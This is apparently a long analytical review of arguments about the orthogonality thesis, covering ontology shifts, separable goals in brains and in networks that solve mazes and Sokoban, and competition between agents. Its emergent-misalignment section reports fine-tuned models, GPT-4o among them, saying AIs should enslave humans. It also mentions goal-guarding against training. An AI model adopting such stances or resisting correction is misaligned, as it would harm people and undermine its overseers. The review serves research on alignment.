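Some concepts may not require such a choice. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that have learned different models of the same environment, and prove that under certain conditions one agent's concepts are a function of the other's. Roughly, a concept qualifies if you can work it out from any of several parts of the world and, once you know it, learning about one part doesn't help you predict the others. The setting of a machine that bends paperclips might qualify. You can work out the setting from any large handful of clips, and once you know it, examining one handful doesn't help you predict the next. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result. They also point to evidence that translation is often possible in practice, since people understand one another's language and neural networks seem to contain many concepts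 that humans can recognise.

This helps with goals stated in the right kind of concepts, but the strong thesis covers all tractable goals, and some may be much harder to translate. Taylor suspects that the category "paperclip" seems most natural to minds of roughly human intelligence and increasingly strange to smarter ones.

If that is true, the people whom the aliens pay for paperclips would also have to decide what counts as a paperclip after a revolution in physics. They would face the same problem as the maximiser if the aliens' offer were as vague as its goal. A goal that translates awkwardly is hard for everyone to interpret, so the difficulty doesn't clearly handicap an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake. This reply protects Yudkowsky's version of the thesis, but anyone who uses it concedes that the agent may end up pursuing something that its original goal didn't fully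 determine.

### Drift or conflict

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the designers of logical induction, argues that new understanding threatens an agent's values whether or not the agent fully absorbs it. If the agent absorbs the new understanding, its concepts change, and its values change with them. If the agent keeps it separate, something else has to do the understanding, and must be able to direct attention, make plans and apply the ideas in new situations. Those abilities make it a second agent, whose aims may conflict with the first agent's. An agent that learns a great deal must therefore accept either a lot of drift in its values or a lot of internal conflict.

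Part of the reasoning is that an agent can't fully check advice it doesn't understand. It could rediscover the laws of electrical circuits to check that its circuit-designing component was honest. But checking everything this way would take a lot of work, and the component might still be free to make some choices that a check wouldn't catch.

Benson-Tilsen uses "values" broadly to mean almost any way part of a mind controls the rest of the mind or the world. In this sense, nearly all learning changes an agent's values, though the agent might still want paperclips as much as before. The dilemma threatens final goals only if new understanding comes with significant aims of its own, as a simulated civilisation might well but a table of boiling points wouldn't.

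Benson-Tilsen also considers a way the agent might keep its goal. It could use its new understanding to find plans, but follow only those whose consequences have a clear meaning in its old concepts. Suppose one plan yields 700 paperclips under every translation of "paperclip", while another yields 900 objects that all count as paperclips under one translation, but none of which count under another. The agent would choose the first plan. It would keep its goal, but it may be giving up 200 paperclips, and the loss could grow if more of the best plans became ambiguous.

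The agent could instead treat the right translation as uncertain. It would then choose the second plan if it gave the favourable translation a probability above 7/9, because 7/9 × 900 = 700. But no observation can show which probability is correct, so the agent's probability would be an opinion, much like the price of an undecidable statement. This similarity is one reason to think that Taylor's arguments from logical induction and from ontology are about the same problem.

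### Do goals get compressed too?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that as AI systems become more intelligent, they represent more facts about the world with fewer and simpler concepts. If the same pressure toward compression acts on their goals, their goals will get simpler too. Ngo thinks the simplest goals resemble filling the universe with copies of some tiny molecular shape, or "squiggle". One reason is that you can score such a goal separately in each small volume of space and add up the results. You can't do that with freedom or justice, because a cubic nanometre contains no facts about either.

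One objection is that a shorter description doesn't make a goal simpler in the relevant sense. Suppose describing a diamond takes 1,000 bits in an agent's old concepts and 100 in its new ones. The agent still ranks outcomes by the amount of diamond. Its goal would change only if it saved a few more bits by dropping a distinction, for example by counting all carbon as diamond.

Ngo's argument therefore works only if the pressure removes distinctions from goals as well as shortening their descriptions. Ngo expects this because the line between goals and beliefs isn't clean, and says that in humans, wanting something often seems roughly equivalent to a deep belief that it would be good. An agent that drops an important distinction from its beliefs will make bad predictions and may notice the mistake, but it gets no such warning if it drops one from its final goal. Ngo's worry is therefore more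 plausible for an agent that mixes its goals with its beliefs. An agent that could tell them apart would have the same reason to protect its goal from careless compression as Gandhi has to refuse the pill.

Another commenter doubts that smarter minds have simpler goals overall. Smarter minds may represent any given thing more compactly, but they also represent more things. A dog seems to have more complicated goals than a single-celled paramecium, and the mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that most people can't understand. Ngo's argument could still hold if compression eventually outweighed the growth in what minds represent, but the examples suggest it hasn't yet.

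Ngo reads the orthogonality thesis as a claim about which agents are possible, and so treats it as compatible with a very strong tendency for intelligent agents to simplify their goals.

### Going on making diamonds

Taylor's argument from ontology concludes that intelligence and goals are correlated, because intelligence affects the concepts in which goals are stated. A correlation would count against the claim that all goals are equally likely, but not against a claim about which designs are possible. Even if 99 out of 100 agents lost interest in paperclips when they learned quantum physics, the remaining one could plan just as well. To refute Yudkowsky's strong thesis, Taylor would have to show that keeping the goal made that agent more complicated or less efficient.

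Lumpenspace also argues from changes in ontology, and a commenter replied with a thought experiment in which you try, in good faith, to keep making diamonds as you get smarter. You would face ontological crises and difficult decisions about what counts as a diamond. But you could still pursue something like your original goal, and you would act very differently than if you had started out wanting staples. Learning more physics doesn't make all possible arrangements of the universe equally attractive.

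This is a convincing argument against diagonality, which Taylor also rejects, but less so as a defence of a fixed goal, because an agent could interpret its goal in good faith at every step and still end up far from the original. Another commenter observed that physics students don't usually change their taste in art or stop having sex after a course on quantum mechanics. But few of those students' goals were about particles. Someone else pointed out that gaining or losing a belief in God can change what people want.

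Taylor has thought about the translation problem for a long time and doubts that it has a satisfactory solution. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, considers this very weak evidence that it has none, and suggests there may be a general method for moving from any ontology to any other. Taylor promises to reconsider if someone finds one. Wei Dai is right that an unsolved problem may still be solvable, but a defender of the strong thesis must also assume that every tractable goal has an acceptable translation that an agent can find without special effort. Taylor has to assume that some don't, and nobody has proved either assumption.

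The size of the changes in values is also unknown. Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are roughly 3 degrees apart, or almost diagonal, but admits that the question behind this number is unclear. One commenter guessed 60 degrees.

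## Do brains and trained networks contain a separate goal?

Engineers wrote the corridor robot's goal into a file. Evolution and machine learning produce agents without anyone writing such a file, so researchers have to look inside them to see whether anything serves the same function. The strong thesis requires only that suitable designs are possible, so it doesn't depend on what they find. But people often picture real agents as intelligence engines, and experiments can show how accurate that picture is.

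If an agent has a separate goal, someone should be able to find the component that holds it and change that component so that the agent pursues a different goal. The agent should also pursue the new goal about as well as it pursued the old one, since an edit that only makes a robot bump into walls hasn't given it a new goal.

Other edits can look like a change of goal. Suppose the robot is going right to fetch clips from room 5. If you alter its map to show the clips in room 1, it goes left, but its goal is still to fetch clips. If you alter its plan so that it pauses in room 3, it still ends up with clips. Its goal changes only if you make it seek something else, such as staples. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) finds technical and conceptual problems both with inferring goals from behaviour and with looking for them in a model's internal states.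 In most of the experiments on trained networks, it is hard to tell a goal from a belief or a plan.

### Clean and messy agents

Carlsmith's *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness* describes two extremes. A clean agent has a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine", and changing the goal in the slot smoothly redirects the engine. A messy agent's behaviour comes from a "tangled kludge of locally-activated heuristics, impulses, desires", and its final goals, instrumental goals, beliefs and abilities are hard to tell apart. Carlsmith treats the distinction as a matter of degree and admits that it isn't fully clear, since even the cleanest agent consists of small computations that have no goals of their own.

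Humans seem to be somewhere in the middle. People can often do a decent job of an unfamiliar task the first time it is described to them, so they have something like an engine that accepts new goals. But much of what they do is closer to habit. You may not want a cookie until you walk past the jar. A bond trader with good instincts will often beat one who reasons about every trade, though the same instincts might fail with cryptocurrency. Carlsmith thinks that a need for flexibility favours explicit reasoning, while a need for speed in familiar situations favours local habits. Even AIs somewhat more capable than humans may therefore stay partly messy. Millidge makes a similar point about planning afresh and storing the answers.

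Carlsmith also imagines two equally capable people applying for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to animal charities. Fred is indifferent to both animals and money, but loves doing the work as efficiently as possible. Because Bob's abilities and values are mixed together, horror and pity would distract him, and Fred would probably do the job better.

In Yudkowsky's story of the aliens, the people who make paperclips for money are in Bob's position, and the agent that wants paperclips is in Fred's. This example is consistent with the strong thesis, which requires the agent that wants paperclips to do at least as well as the people. But it does count against the idea that a single mind would work equally well with any goal in its slot. The effect may often be small. Carlsmith points out that some spies work effectively inside governments they despise.

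Training could give a clean AI a new goal with a tiny adjustment, and its engine would start working toward that goal at once, but for a messy AI, training might also have to change its habits, tastes and patterns of attention. Another part of Carlsmith's report, *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, discusses the idea that once a model is aiming at whatever earns the most reward, training won't change its goal and will improve only its engine. This idea makes most sense for clean agents.

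### Brains

In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that the brain has a division of this general kind. He calls the larger part the Learning Subsystem. It makes up more than 90% of the human brain and includes the cortex. Its outputs are random early in life and gradually become useful with experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. It contains innate reactions, such as getting goosebumps in the cold, and sends rewards to the Learning Subsystem.

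According to Byrnes, a squirrel's cortex and a human's run vaguely similar learning algorithms but receive different rewards. The squirrel might be rewarded for burying nuts and the human for gaining status. Similarly, one machine-learning algorithm can become good at chess or at Go, depending on its inputs and rewards. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* likewise compares the cortex to an untrained network that could learn to drive a car or to produce language equally well.

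Byrnes then suggests that curiosity is probably one of the innate drives an intelligent system needs, at least at first, because a system that knows nothing can't know that exploring is useful. Once it knows a lot, it can explore for the sake of its other goals, as a paperclip maximiser would, and its designers could probably turn the curiosity drive off. So an agent that has to learn everything from experience may not be able to start with just any reward function, although it might end up with almost any goal.

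Byrnes doubts that intelligence needs social instincts. High-functioning sociopaths can understand science, language and other people, carry out elaborate plans, and answer questions about ethics correctly without being moved by the answers. People with autism or schizophrenia and a patient with no amygdala also have general intelligence, though their social drives all differ. Byrnes infers that programmers could leave these instincts out and put in drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance.

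If this is right, sociopaths are a counterexample to the view that any mind that understands morality must be motivated by it. The usual reply, that such minds don't truly understand morality, is less convincing when they can apply moral concepts correctly.

On Byrnes's account, the brain has a separate source of goals, the Steering Subsystem, but doesn't store the goals separately. Researchers can locate this subsystem, and Byrnes expects programmers to be able to build different ones. It supplies rewards but doesn't contain a description of what a person wants, and it has no direct access to concepts like debt or soy sauce. A wish to get out of debt comes from what Byrnes calls a "complicated dance" between innate drives and learned content. If a surgeon could somehow give an adult human a squirrel's Steering Subsystem, the person presumably wouldn't start burying nuts skillfully the next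 morning. They would still have their old plans and habits, which the new rewards would take time to change.

Taylor argues that human values aren't neatly separate from the rest of the mind. People develop the values they act on partly through language, and arguments can change both what they say they value and what they do, as in Taylor's example of the philosopher Peter Singer. People can also start describing altruism as an end in itself rather than a means to selfish ends, while behaving much as before. Even a part of the brain that looks like a store of values may resemble a learned value function, which includes facts about the world. Taylor concludes that if the orthogonality thesis is true, humans may have no identifiable values of the kind it describes.

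Byrnes and Taylor disagree less than they seem to. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* traces all human desires, even for compassion and justice, "directly or indirectly" to innate rewards, and the indirect routes can involve language and reflection. Byrnes gives the example of someone who tells you that you really ought to put pebbles in your ears. You would keep asking why until the answer appealed to something you already found motivating. An argument for helping distant strangers also has to appeal to an existing motivation, but that motivation may be quite general, so the same innate drives could support very different adult values. Taylor's argument works well against the idea that adults have a fixed list of final goals, but less well against the idea that evolution could have given an equally clever species different drives.

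In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that evolved intelligence depends on values at every level. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it, so the taste is both an evaluation and a prediction. Vision picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores everything else. Following Donald Campbell, Heylighen calls these mechanisms "vicarious selectors", because they reject bad actions before natural selection does. They include hormones, pain, learned beliefs and social norms. They often conflict, and no separate module combines their evaluations into a single score.

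Byrnes's account of vision suggests that this is only partly true. An expanding dark blob above a mouse may be a bird, and a circuit in the mouse's brainstem detects the blob and makes the mouse run. Genes can't connect this reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its own categories and the neurons that will represent the blob can't be predicted. The mouse therefore needs two visual systems, one for innate reactions and one that learns patterns of every kind, including many that have never mattered to mice.

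Heylighen also argues that any intelligent agent would need built-in values. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a game of chess has 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences. The real world has far more possibilities, so an agent has to ignore almost all of them, and it uses its values to determine which are relevant. Heylighen thinks that an agent with a neutral model of the world and a single utility function could never finish its calculations.

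Chess programs are a good reply to Heylighen's argument. Winning is their only aim, yet the best ones can tell which positions are promising, so they beat every human without examining every sequence of moves. A paperclip maximiser could likewise learn which facts matter for making paperclips. But what it learned would be specific to paperclips, so its designers might have to retrain it if they wanted staples. Heylighen's argument is therefore more of a problem for separable agents than for the strong thesis, which allows a purpose-built agent for each goal.

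### The network that looked for cheese

Researchers can test these ideas more directly in artificial networks, because they can read and change every number inside them. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this kind, examined a network with 3.5 million parameters that had learned to find a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

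Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes where the network had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They could predict its choice with 82.4% accuracy from only three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the paths diverged. They concluded that the network has at least two goals and that the situation affects which one it pursues.

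They then looked for the cheese goal inside the network. About halfway through, the network represents the maze in 128 channels, each a grid of 16 × 16 numbers. They inspected the channels and found 11 with high values near the cheese. To test what these 11 did, they replaced their values with those from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the choice point in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels mostly carry the position of the cheese, though not only that.

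Next, they raised a single number in one channel, out of 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network. The network often navigated to the corresponding spot in the maze and ignored the real cheese. It could still find a path without any further training, which is what you would hope to see in a separable agent.

The edits gave only partial control, however. For each square in a set of small mazes, the researchers calculated the edited network's probability of taking the direct path there, then converted this to an average probability per step. The average over all squares was 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all 11. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the network would follow a ten-step path without a mistake only about 1% of the time (0.647^10 ≈ 0.013). Some squares were much easier targets than others, and those far from the usual route to the corner were the hardest. Moving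 the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

Other edits worked in only one direction, which shouldn't happen with a goal slot. The researchers recorded how the network's internal values changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this difference made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar edit for the top right corner attracted the network to that corner, but subtracting it didn't repel the network.

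It is also doubtful that these edits changed a goal. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese pattern often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. Raising one number may similarly have given the network the wrong location for the cheese, as altering the map did to the robot. In a network this simple, there may be no fact about whether a channel means "the cheese is here" or "go here". To show that the goal had changed, you would have to make the network seek a different kind of thing, such as the longest dead end, in new mazes.

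### Plans for pushing boxes

Researchers have found clearer evidence of planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which you push boxes onto target squares. You can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. The networks use a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, which has no built-in world model or planner. They learned from reward by trial and error, but rivalled systems with built-in planning.

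In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) showed that one of these networks had learned to plan. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's internal state the direction from which the player would next step onto each square and the direction in which a box would next leave it. These predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the routes became more accurate, as you would expect if the network was using the time to plan.

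They then changed the network's plans by adding the probes' patterns to its internal state. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally took the short one. The added patterns marked the short route as one the network would never use and directed the network towards the long one. They counted a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. In some levels the routes were for the player, and in others they were for a box. The table compares these edits with edits of the same size in random directions.

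| Layer edited | Player's route: probe pattern | Player's route: random pattern | Box's route: probe pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The network kept both its competence and its goal after the edits, since every success ended with the boxes on the targets. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also uses probes on this type of network. It argues that most of the levels Bush and colleagues used don't require long-term planning, and uses harder levels instead.

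Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the planning happens:

1. The network stores its plan in channels that each stand for a direction. A high value for a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right.
2. It starts short pieces of path at the boxes and at the targets.
3. Learned weights extend each piece by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
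4. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase its last few steps, so that another path can take over.
5. When paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The weights in step 3 amount to part of a world model, because they encode where a box ends up after each push. The researchers checked their account by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 channels that hold paths reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. To match the size of the smaller group, they also erased 37 path channels at random, which reduced it by 41.3%. After they made the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, a network trained only on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 one.

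These networks contain a recognisable planner, but a goal is much harder to find. Eight channels mostly mark the targets, with some marking boxes or the player. Changing them might send a box to the wrong square, but this would again be like altering the robot's map. The aim of getting boxes onto targets seems to lie in the planner itself, because its paths start at boxes and targets. A network that only ever needs one goal does not need to store it separately. To make the network keep boxes *off* the targets, you might have to rebuild the planner, since there is no obvious number to change.

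### Must a capable agent have a world model?

A theorem shows that part of the intelligence-engine picture must be right for agents that serve many goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. The agent sees the whole state of its world, which has finitely many states and fixed rules, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as "reach the store, then fetch wire, then return", or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ is 0 for a perfect agent.

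The theorem is that anyone who knows how the agent responds to these goals can work out the rules of its world. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. Suppose a button makes a paperclip with some unknown probability. You ask the agent either to turn left and get at most 50 clips from 100 presses, or to turn right and get more than 50. A competent agent turns towards the more likely result. You then repeat the question with other numbers in place of 50. If the agent turns right for every number up to about 70 and left after that, the button must work about 70% of the time.

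With P = 0.7, n = 101 and a perfect agent, the formula gives a maximum error of about 0.065. At n = 401 the maximum error is about 0.032, so an agent that can handle goals four times as long needs a model about twice as accurate. If the agent is only half as likely to succeed as the best possible agent, the maximum error for n = 101 rises to about 0.092. So even a rather unreliable agent needs an accurate model if it can pursue long goals.

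Richens and colleagues also prove that this doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. You can learn nothing about the world's probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if they are perfect. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method still worked when they relaxed the assumptions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, but they could recover a model with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the world or act partly at random, and to less general agents.

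The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the predictive information in a world model, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. It shows even less about values, because the person who questions the agent supplies a new goal each time, and the theorem doesn't require the agent to have any final goal of its own.

This also explains why the result doesn't conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behaviour can't identify an agent's goal. They assumed that the observer knows neither the goal nor the planner. Here the observer knows the goal and that the agent is good at achieving it, so the observer only has to work out the facts about the world. Because the goal is known, the observer can't explain the same behaviour with different beliefs by changing the agent's values to compensate, as with Ada and Ben.

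The theorem may also apply to an agent with one final goal, if that goal is ambitious enough to require many different instrumental goals. But the theorem doesn't imply that the final goal is stored in a separate place, and the Sokoban networks suggest that it may not be.

### Language models trained on bad code

Heylighen argues that large language models don't keep goals apart from abilities, even though they can take on a much greater variety of tasks than a Sokoban network. They learn knowledge and values together from human writing. He says that a model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is ..." will almost certainly not express approval, and that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest human bodies as a raw material, however clever it was. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these models.

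An experiment from 2025 makes this hard to accept as it stands. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant responding to coding requests with code that contained security flaws it didn't mention. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

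When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same code but its other answers stayed normal, so the flawed code alone didn't cause the misaligned answers. The first model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly write bad code. A version of the study published in *Nature* in 2026 reported misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases.

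Later work showed that a small change to a model can produce the same effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and 99% were coherent, compared with 67% coherent answers from an earlier model trained on insecure code. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. In a larger model, they produced it with an adapter that adds varying amounts of one fixed pattern to the output of a single layer.

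In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern inside GPT-4o associated with toxic characters in text. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour.

You could take all this as evidence for a goal slot. The retrained models keep their language and general knowledge, but a tiny, reversible change at a known place makes them use these abilities for very different ends. If a few thousand examples can change a model's values and leave most of its knowledge in place, the two can't be as inseparable as Heylighen suggests.

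But the experiments also show that values are entangled with one another and with apparently unrelated skills. In an intelligence engine, replacing clips with staples wouldn't affect anything else the agent cared about, but in these experiments, training a model on code changed what it said about human freedom. Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), tried to train a model to give bad medical advice and behave normally otherwise. They succeeded only by adding a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. A general change in behaviour fitted the training examples more efficiently and was more stable than a narrow one.

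The answers are weak evidence about the models' goals. A model that recommends enslaving humanity in one answer out of five, and is otherwise polite, doesn't look like an agent that maximises a stored utility function. An answer saying that AIs should rule also doesn't show that the model would act to bring this about. These experiments mostly measured the models' replies to short questions. To show that a model had a new goal, researchers would have to find it pursuing the same end across many long tasks, with its usual skill.

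A plausible explanation for both sets of findings is that language models learn many characters from human writing, each with its own values, and that a small change can switch a model from one to another. Large changes in values would then be easy only when they lead to a familiar sort of character. Human writing is full of villains, so a few thousand examples of bad code may be enough to evoke one. It contains far fewer characters who want only to fill the universe with paperclips, so getting a model to pursue that goal consistently and above everything else might take much more training.

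## Do competition and bargaining favour some goals?

An engineer might build a paperclip maximiser that doesn't last, because it has to share the world with other agents. Perhaps selection favours agents with certain goals, which grow faster and end up owning almost everything. This could happen even if no agent ever changed its goal. Bargaining is a separate argument, in which an agent has a reason to change its goal deliberately because doing so might get it a better deal from its neighbours.

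### Land on the drive to think

The philosopher Nick Land holds that the drive for more intelligence is the only goal that lasts. He starts from Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any advanced AI would try to survive, gather resources and improve itself, because these things help with almost any final goal. *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes Land rejecting the claim that "values are transcendent in relation to intelligence", meaning that values come from outside intelligence, which merely serves them. In his view, Omohundro's drives are the only final goals that matter. He argues that nature has never produced a final goal except by exaggerating an instrumental one, and that an AI that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent will outcompete any AI that uses it for something else.

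The point about nature is fair but limited. Evolution made sugar and sex enjoyable because they led to survival and children, and people now want sugar and sex for their own sake. But this shows that many different means can become ends, so it doesn't single out intelligence.

Land also rewrites the story of Gandhi's pill so that the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent, but might change his values in ways he can't foresee, because only someone who has taken it can think the changes through. Land considers refusing the pill self-defeating, since Gandhi would be trusting something other than intelligence to tell him what to do. A critic on LessWrong pointed out that Gandhi could instead look for a way of getting smarter that puts his values at less risk, or first work out what preserving them would mean. Someone replied that so much thinking would itself change his values. The critic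 answered that some people think about the foundations of ethics and decide to keep the values they have.

An agent may have good reason to refuse Land's pill, because the unknown values it would acquire might work against its present goal. Land's better argument is that agents that refuse the pill will lose to agents that take it.

### The burdens of a narrow goal

Lumpenspace develops this argument in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, where Land's position becomes the claim that survival, resources and greater ability are "what agency becomes under selection". Lumpenspace doesn't expect a superintelligence to be kind. The claim is that intelligence is "not a neutral engine" to which an engineer can bolt any goal, and that in a competitive world the advantage goes to goals that lead naturally through greater intelligence, more options and better world models. A paperclip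 maximiser in such a world would have to do five things:

1. Learn enough science, economics and strategy to defeat everyone else.
2. Keep the concept of a paperclip coherent as its picture of the world changes.
3. Go on wanting paperclips after discovering that it wants them only because of an accident of training.
4. Refuse changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive.
5. Defend itself against rivals that aim directly at general ability.

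Every competing agent has to learn science and strategy, so that burden doesn't count against a paperclip goal in particular. Having a goal that came from an accident of training doesn't seem to be much of a burden either. A commenter predicted that Yudkowsky would say the AI will notice where its goal came from and won't care, just as people know that evolution produced their values and care about them anyway. The agent can refuse changes to its goal for the same reason Gandhi refused the original pill.

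Lumpenspace admits that people manage well enough with the concept of a paperclip, but argues that an agent competing for the whole reachable universe would have to keep translating between fundamental physics and bent wire, and might lose to a rival that didn't. But a rival that wants intelligence for its own sake has a translation problem too. Another commenter observed that there are endlessly many ways to become more intelligent, just as there are many directions in which mathematics can grow. The rival has to decide which of them count.

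Besides the two results about training targets and inherited goals, Lumpenspace lists three that would count against the selection argument. The first is that, in complex environments, agents with rigid, narrow targets routinely beat agents that optimise for intelligence. The second is that reflection does not unsettle narrow goals, in humans or AIs. The third is that some agent locks in a narrow goal before selection has time to act. The contest between agents would be the most direct test. To test the paperclip maximiser fairly, though, it should include an agent that has a narrow *final* goal and is free to seek intelligence as a means, because an agent with rigid behaviour is a much weaker opponent.

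### How small differences compound

Selection can strongly favour one agent over another even when they differ only slightly. Suppose two agents start with equal resources and can double them in every period, but one of them spends 1% on paperclips before each doubling. Its resources grow by a factor of 1.98 instead of 2, so after n periods it has 0.99^n times as much as its rival. The table shows this ratio for 1% and two other rates of spending.

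| Spent on paperclips each period | After 10 periods | After 100 periods | After 1,000 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | practically nothing |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

In Christiano's toy race, a project with a 5% handicap still had a 48% chance of winning because the handicap applied only once. If the same handicap applied in every period, it would ruin the project within a hundred periods.

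But a paperclip maximiser doesn't have to spend anything along the way. If it cares about the final number of paperclips, it can make none until period 1,000, when it is exactly as large as its rival, and then turn everything it owns into paperclips. It gets about 23,000 times as many this way as it would by spending 1% in each period and converting the rest at the end.

In a 2012 blog post, Carl Shulman imagined two civilisations that start colonising the universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could also expand at nearly full speed and start creating happy lives only after reaching the most distant galaxies.

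The Eudaimonians' one unavoidable handicap is that their probes have to carry the goal. Shulman estimated that this would slow them very little. A probe needs an enormous store of software, star maps and technical knowledge, so instructions about what to do at the end might add one part in a billion to the data. Because the data make up only a small part of the probe's mass, the instructions might slow it by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts, and chance events such as meteorite impacts would matter far more.

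The race has to end, because the universe is expanding and only galaxies within some billions of light years are reachable. If it went on for ever, even this handicap would eventually be decisive, since the faster probes would surround the slower ones.

The economist Robin Hanson agreed in the comments that the strategy could work, but said it would require a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

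### When waiting fails

In *Video and transcript of talk on “Can goodness compete?”* (2025), Carlsmith discusses the general version of Shulman's argument, which Christiano named the strategy-stealing assumption. An agent with good values can copy whatever a paperclip maximiser does to gain resources, and the two need to differ only in how they use the resources at the end. A paperclip maximiser can likewise copy its rivals.

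Locusts are Carlsmith's main example of how this could fail. A locust might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't normally do that, because it wants the galaxy for paperclips. If two agents both want to use the galaxies, they can agree not to waste them. Neither can make that deal with a locust, because the locust wants to burn them.

Shulman had partly answered this. Burning resources for speed is most useful early on, when there is still a lot to claim, and the Eudaimonians would do it too for as long as it left them with more in the end. The locusts would gain an advantage only by continuing when burning resources uses up more than it gains. Carlsmith thinks the size of this advantage depends on the physics of space colonisation, and is wary of confident claims that defenders would win wars in space. If attackers had the advantage, patient agents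 might have to keep building weapons for as long as the locusts did, and might never get to pursue what they value. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum gives more than a 30% chance that competition will go on shaping values indefinitely.

Waiting also fails if a goal requires using resources or showing restraint now. An agent that wants to protect frail biological humans can't leave them undefended until the race is over, and one that refuses to lie can't copy a rival's lies. Finally, an agent may have to use resources to make sure its descendants share its goal, while a rival that doesn't care what its descendants want can keep those resources.

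Most of these cases don't affect Yudkowsky's version of the strong thesis. If the aliens paid people to keep frail humans safe, those people would also have to spend money on protection throughout the race. If the aliens paid for paperclips, the people would be just as reluctant to burn a galaxy. The work of keeping a goal is a problem for the thesis, because under Yudkowsky's rule a defender can't excuse it. If that work took 1% of an agent's resources in every period, the agent would shrink relative to its rival as quickly as the one in the table.

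Shulman expects that keeping a goal intact will take very few resources, since computers can compare copies and correct errors far more reliably than animals can copy their genes. Such checks protect the text of a goal, but don't settle what the text means once the agent's concepts have changed. Lumpenspace likewise accepts that a paperclip maximiser can do science and hoard computing power as a means to paperclips, but says this doesn't show that its motives will survive reflection and surprises. So the deferral reply seems to defeat the simple argument that a narrow goal slows an agent down, but leaves open the older question of whether the agent can keep the goal using few resources.

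### Does selection favour intelligence?

Locusts are a problem for Land as well. A commenter on lumpenspace's essay pointed out that thinking uses energy, so selection works against any intelligence that uses more energy than it helps to obtain. New intelligence has sometimes opened up new sources of energy, but if technology reaches a limit, there may be no more to find. The winners could then be probes with just enough intelligence to copy themselves and consume everything. Another commenter mentioned ants, which thrive because they are finely adapted to their surroundings.

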